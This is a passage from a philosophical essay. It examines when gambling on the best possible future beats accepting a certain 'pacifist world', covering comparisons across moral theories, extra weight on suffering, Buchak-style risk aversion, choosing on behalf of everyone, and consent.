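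That average assumes that the difference between an empty world and the best one is equally important on both theories. MacAskill and Assadi list several other ways to put theories on a common scale, such as assuming that the difference between the worst possible world and the best one is equally important on both. Suppose the worst world is −100 on the easygoing theory and −10,000 on the demanding one. To make the two ranges equal, we have to divide every value on the demanding theory by about 50. The best world then averages about 51 and the pacifist world about 40, which gives a threshold of 79 per cent.

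Only the method of comparing the two theories has changed, not the theories or their probabilities. Philosophers disagree about which method is right and whether such comparisons are meaningful. In this example, this disagreement matters to someone who estimates *q* at 65 per cent, but not to someone who estimates it at 95 per cent.

Giving more weight to suffering has a more predictable effect. MacAskill estimates that, after allowing for moral uncertainty, bad things should count for 4 to 10 times as much as good ones. This would lower the cruel world's value from −100 to between −400 and −1,000, and raise the threshold for a pacifist world worth 80 from 90 per cent to between 96 and 98 per cent.

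Some theories make the weight enormous. MacAskill and Assadi consider a view on which good things have an upper limit but bad things have no lower one. If one happy solar system nearly reaches the limit, while misery around each of the 10²² stars within reach adds equally to the total, then the worst possible future is more than 10²² times as bad as the best is good. Even a tiny difference in the chance of such a future would outweigh everything else. Someone who held this view should choose whichever world made that future less likely, probably the pacifist one, since nobody in it would create such misery on purpose. But they might have to prefer an empty world to both.

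On the minimalist views that Ajantaival defends, no world is better than an empty one. If failure means an empty world, success is therefore no better than failure, so *B* − *F* is zero or negative and the formula does not apply. The formula still works if failure means a cruel world.

### Aversion to risk

Many people would refuse the gamble even if its expected value were slightly higher. In MacAskill and Assadi's informal polls, most people would not accept a gamble with even odds of immediate death or an indefinitely long life of the best possible experiences. MacAskill and Assadi note that these people may want to avoid dying rather than dislike risk in general.

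In the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, it can be rational to give extra weight to a gamble's worse outcomes. In a simple version, a chance *q* of improving on the worst outcome counts as only *q*², so an even chance counts as a quarter. The gamble is better than the pacifist world only if *q*² exceeds the earlier threshold. For a pacifist world worth 80, *q* must exceed 89 per cent instead of 80 if failure is empty, and 95 per cent instead of 90 if it is cruel. For a pacifist world worth 20, the threshold rises from 20 to 45 per cent if failure is empty.

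Making this adjustment twice would be a mistake. Someone who says that the pacifist world is as good as an 80 per cent chance of the best world may already have allowed for their dislike of risk. Without that dislike, they might have said 64 per cent, since 0.8² is 0.64. People who adjust the threshold should first check that their values measure only how good each world is.

MacAskill suspects that this caution comes from ordinary life and may not suit decisions about the whole future. A second million pounds does much less for a person than the first, so it is sensible not to risk the first to get it. But if twice as many happy people are always twice as good, a second galaxy of them adds as much value as the first. He therefore concludes that "some real chance" of a nearly ideal result is worth more than the certainty of an acceptable one. This conclusion assumes that value grows with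 resources without limit, which many people reject. Applying it also requires a figure for "some real chance", since a 5 per cent chance is real but would not justify giving up a pacifist world worth 20.

### Choosing for everyone

Anyone who gambles with the future puts billions of others at risk, unlike a person who gambles with their own savings. Suppose the best world is worth 100 and an empty one is worth 0, and that 60 per cent of people value a pacifist world at 90 while 40 per cent value it at 30. If *q*, the chance that the gamble leads to the best world, is 70 per cent, the gamble has an expected value of 70, so the first group should refuse it and the second should accept it. A vote would therefore reject the gamble, although averaging everyone's values would favour it, because the pacifist world's average value is only 66.

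It is also unclear whether anyone has the right to act on such a calculation. JackM quoted an exchange in which the economist Tyler Cowen doubted that any utilitarian would side with aliens who wanted to take over the Earth, even if they would be happier here than humans. The philosopher Peter Singer replied that he would. Another reader found this chilling and compared it to joining a war of extermination against Native Americans because the settlers would make better use of the land. Someone may agree with Singer about which outcome is better and still think he has no right to impose it.

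MacAskill says that his argument does not require people to maximise the good by every available means, and he leaves open whether a great future has to come about through a just or legitimate process. If it does, that requirement could set a separate limit on risk. For example, if nobody may expose others to more than a 1 per cent risk of extinction without their consent, and failure would mean extinction, then *q* must be at least 99 per cent, however little the pacifist world is worth.

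Imposing the pacifist world may also wrong people, even if they are glad of it afterwards, because it would change their characters without their consent. Someone who may impose neither the gamble nor the pacifist world has to leave things as they are. But continuing in the violent world also exposes everyone to a risk of catastrophe without their consent.
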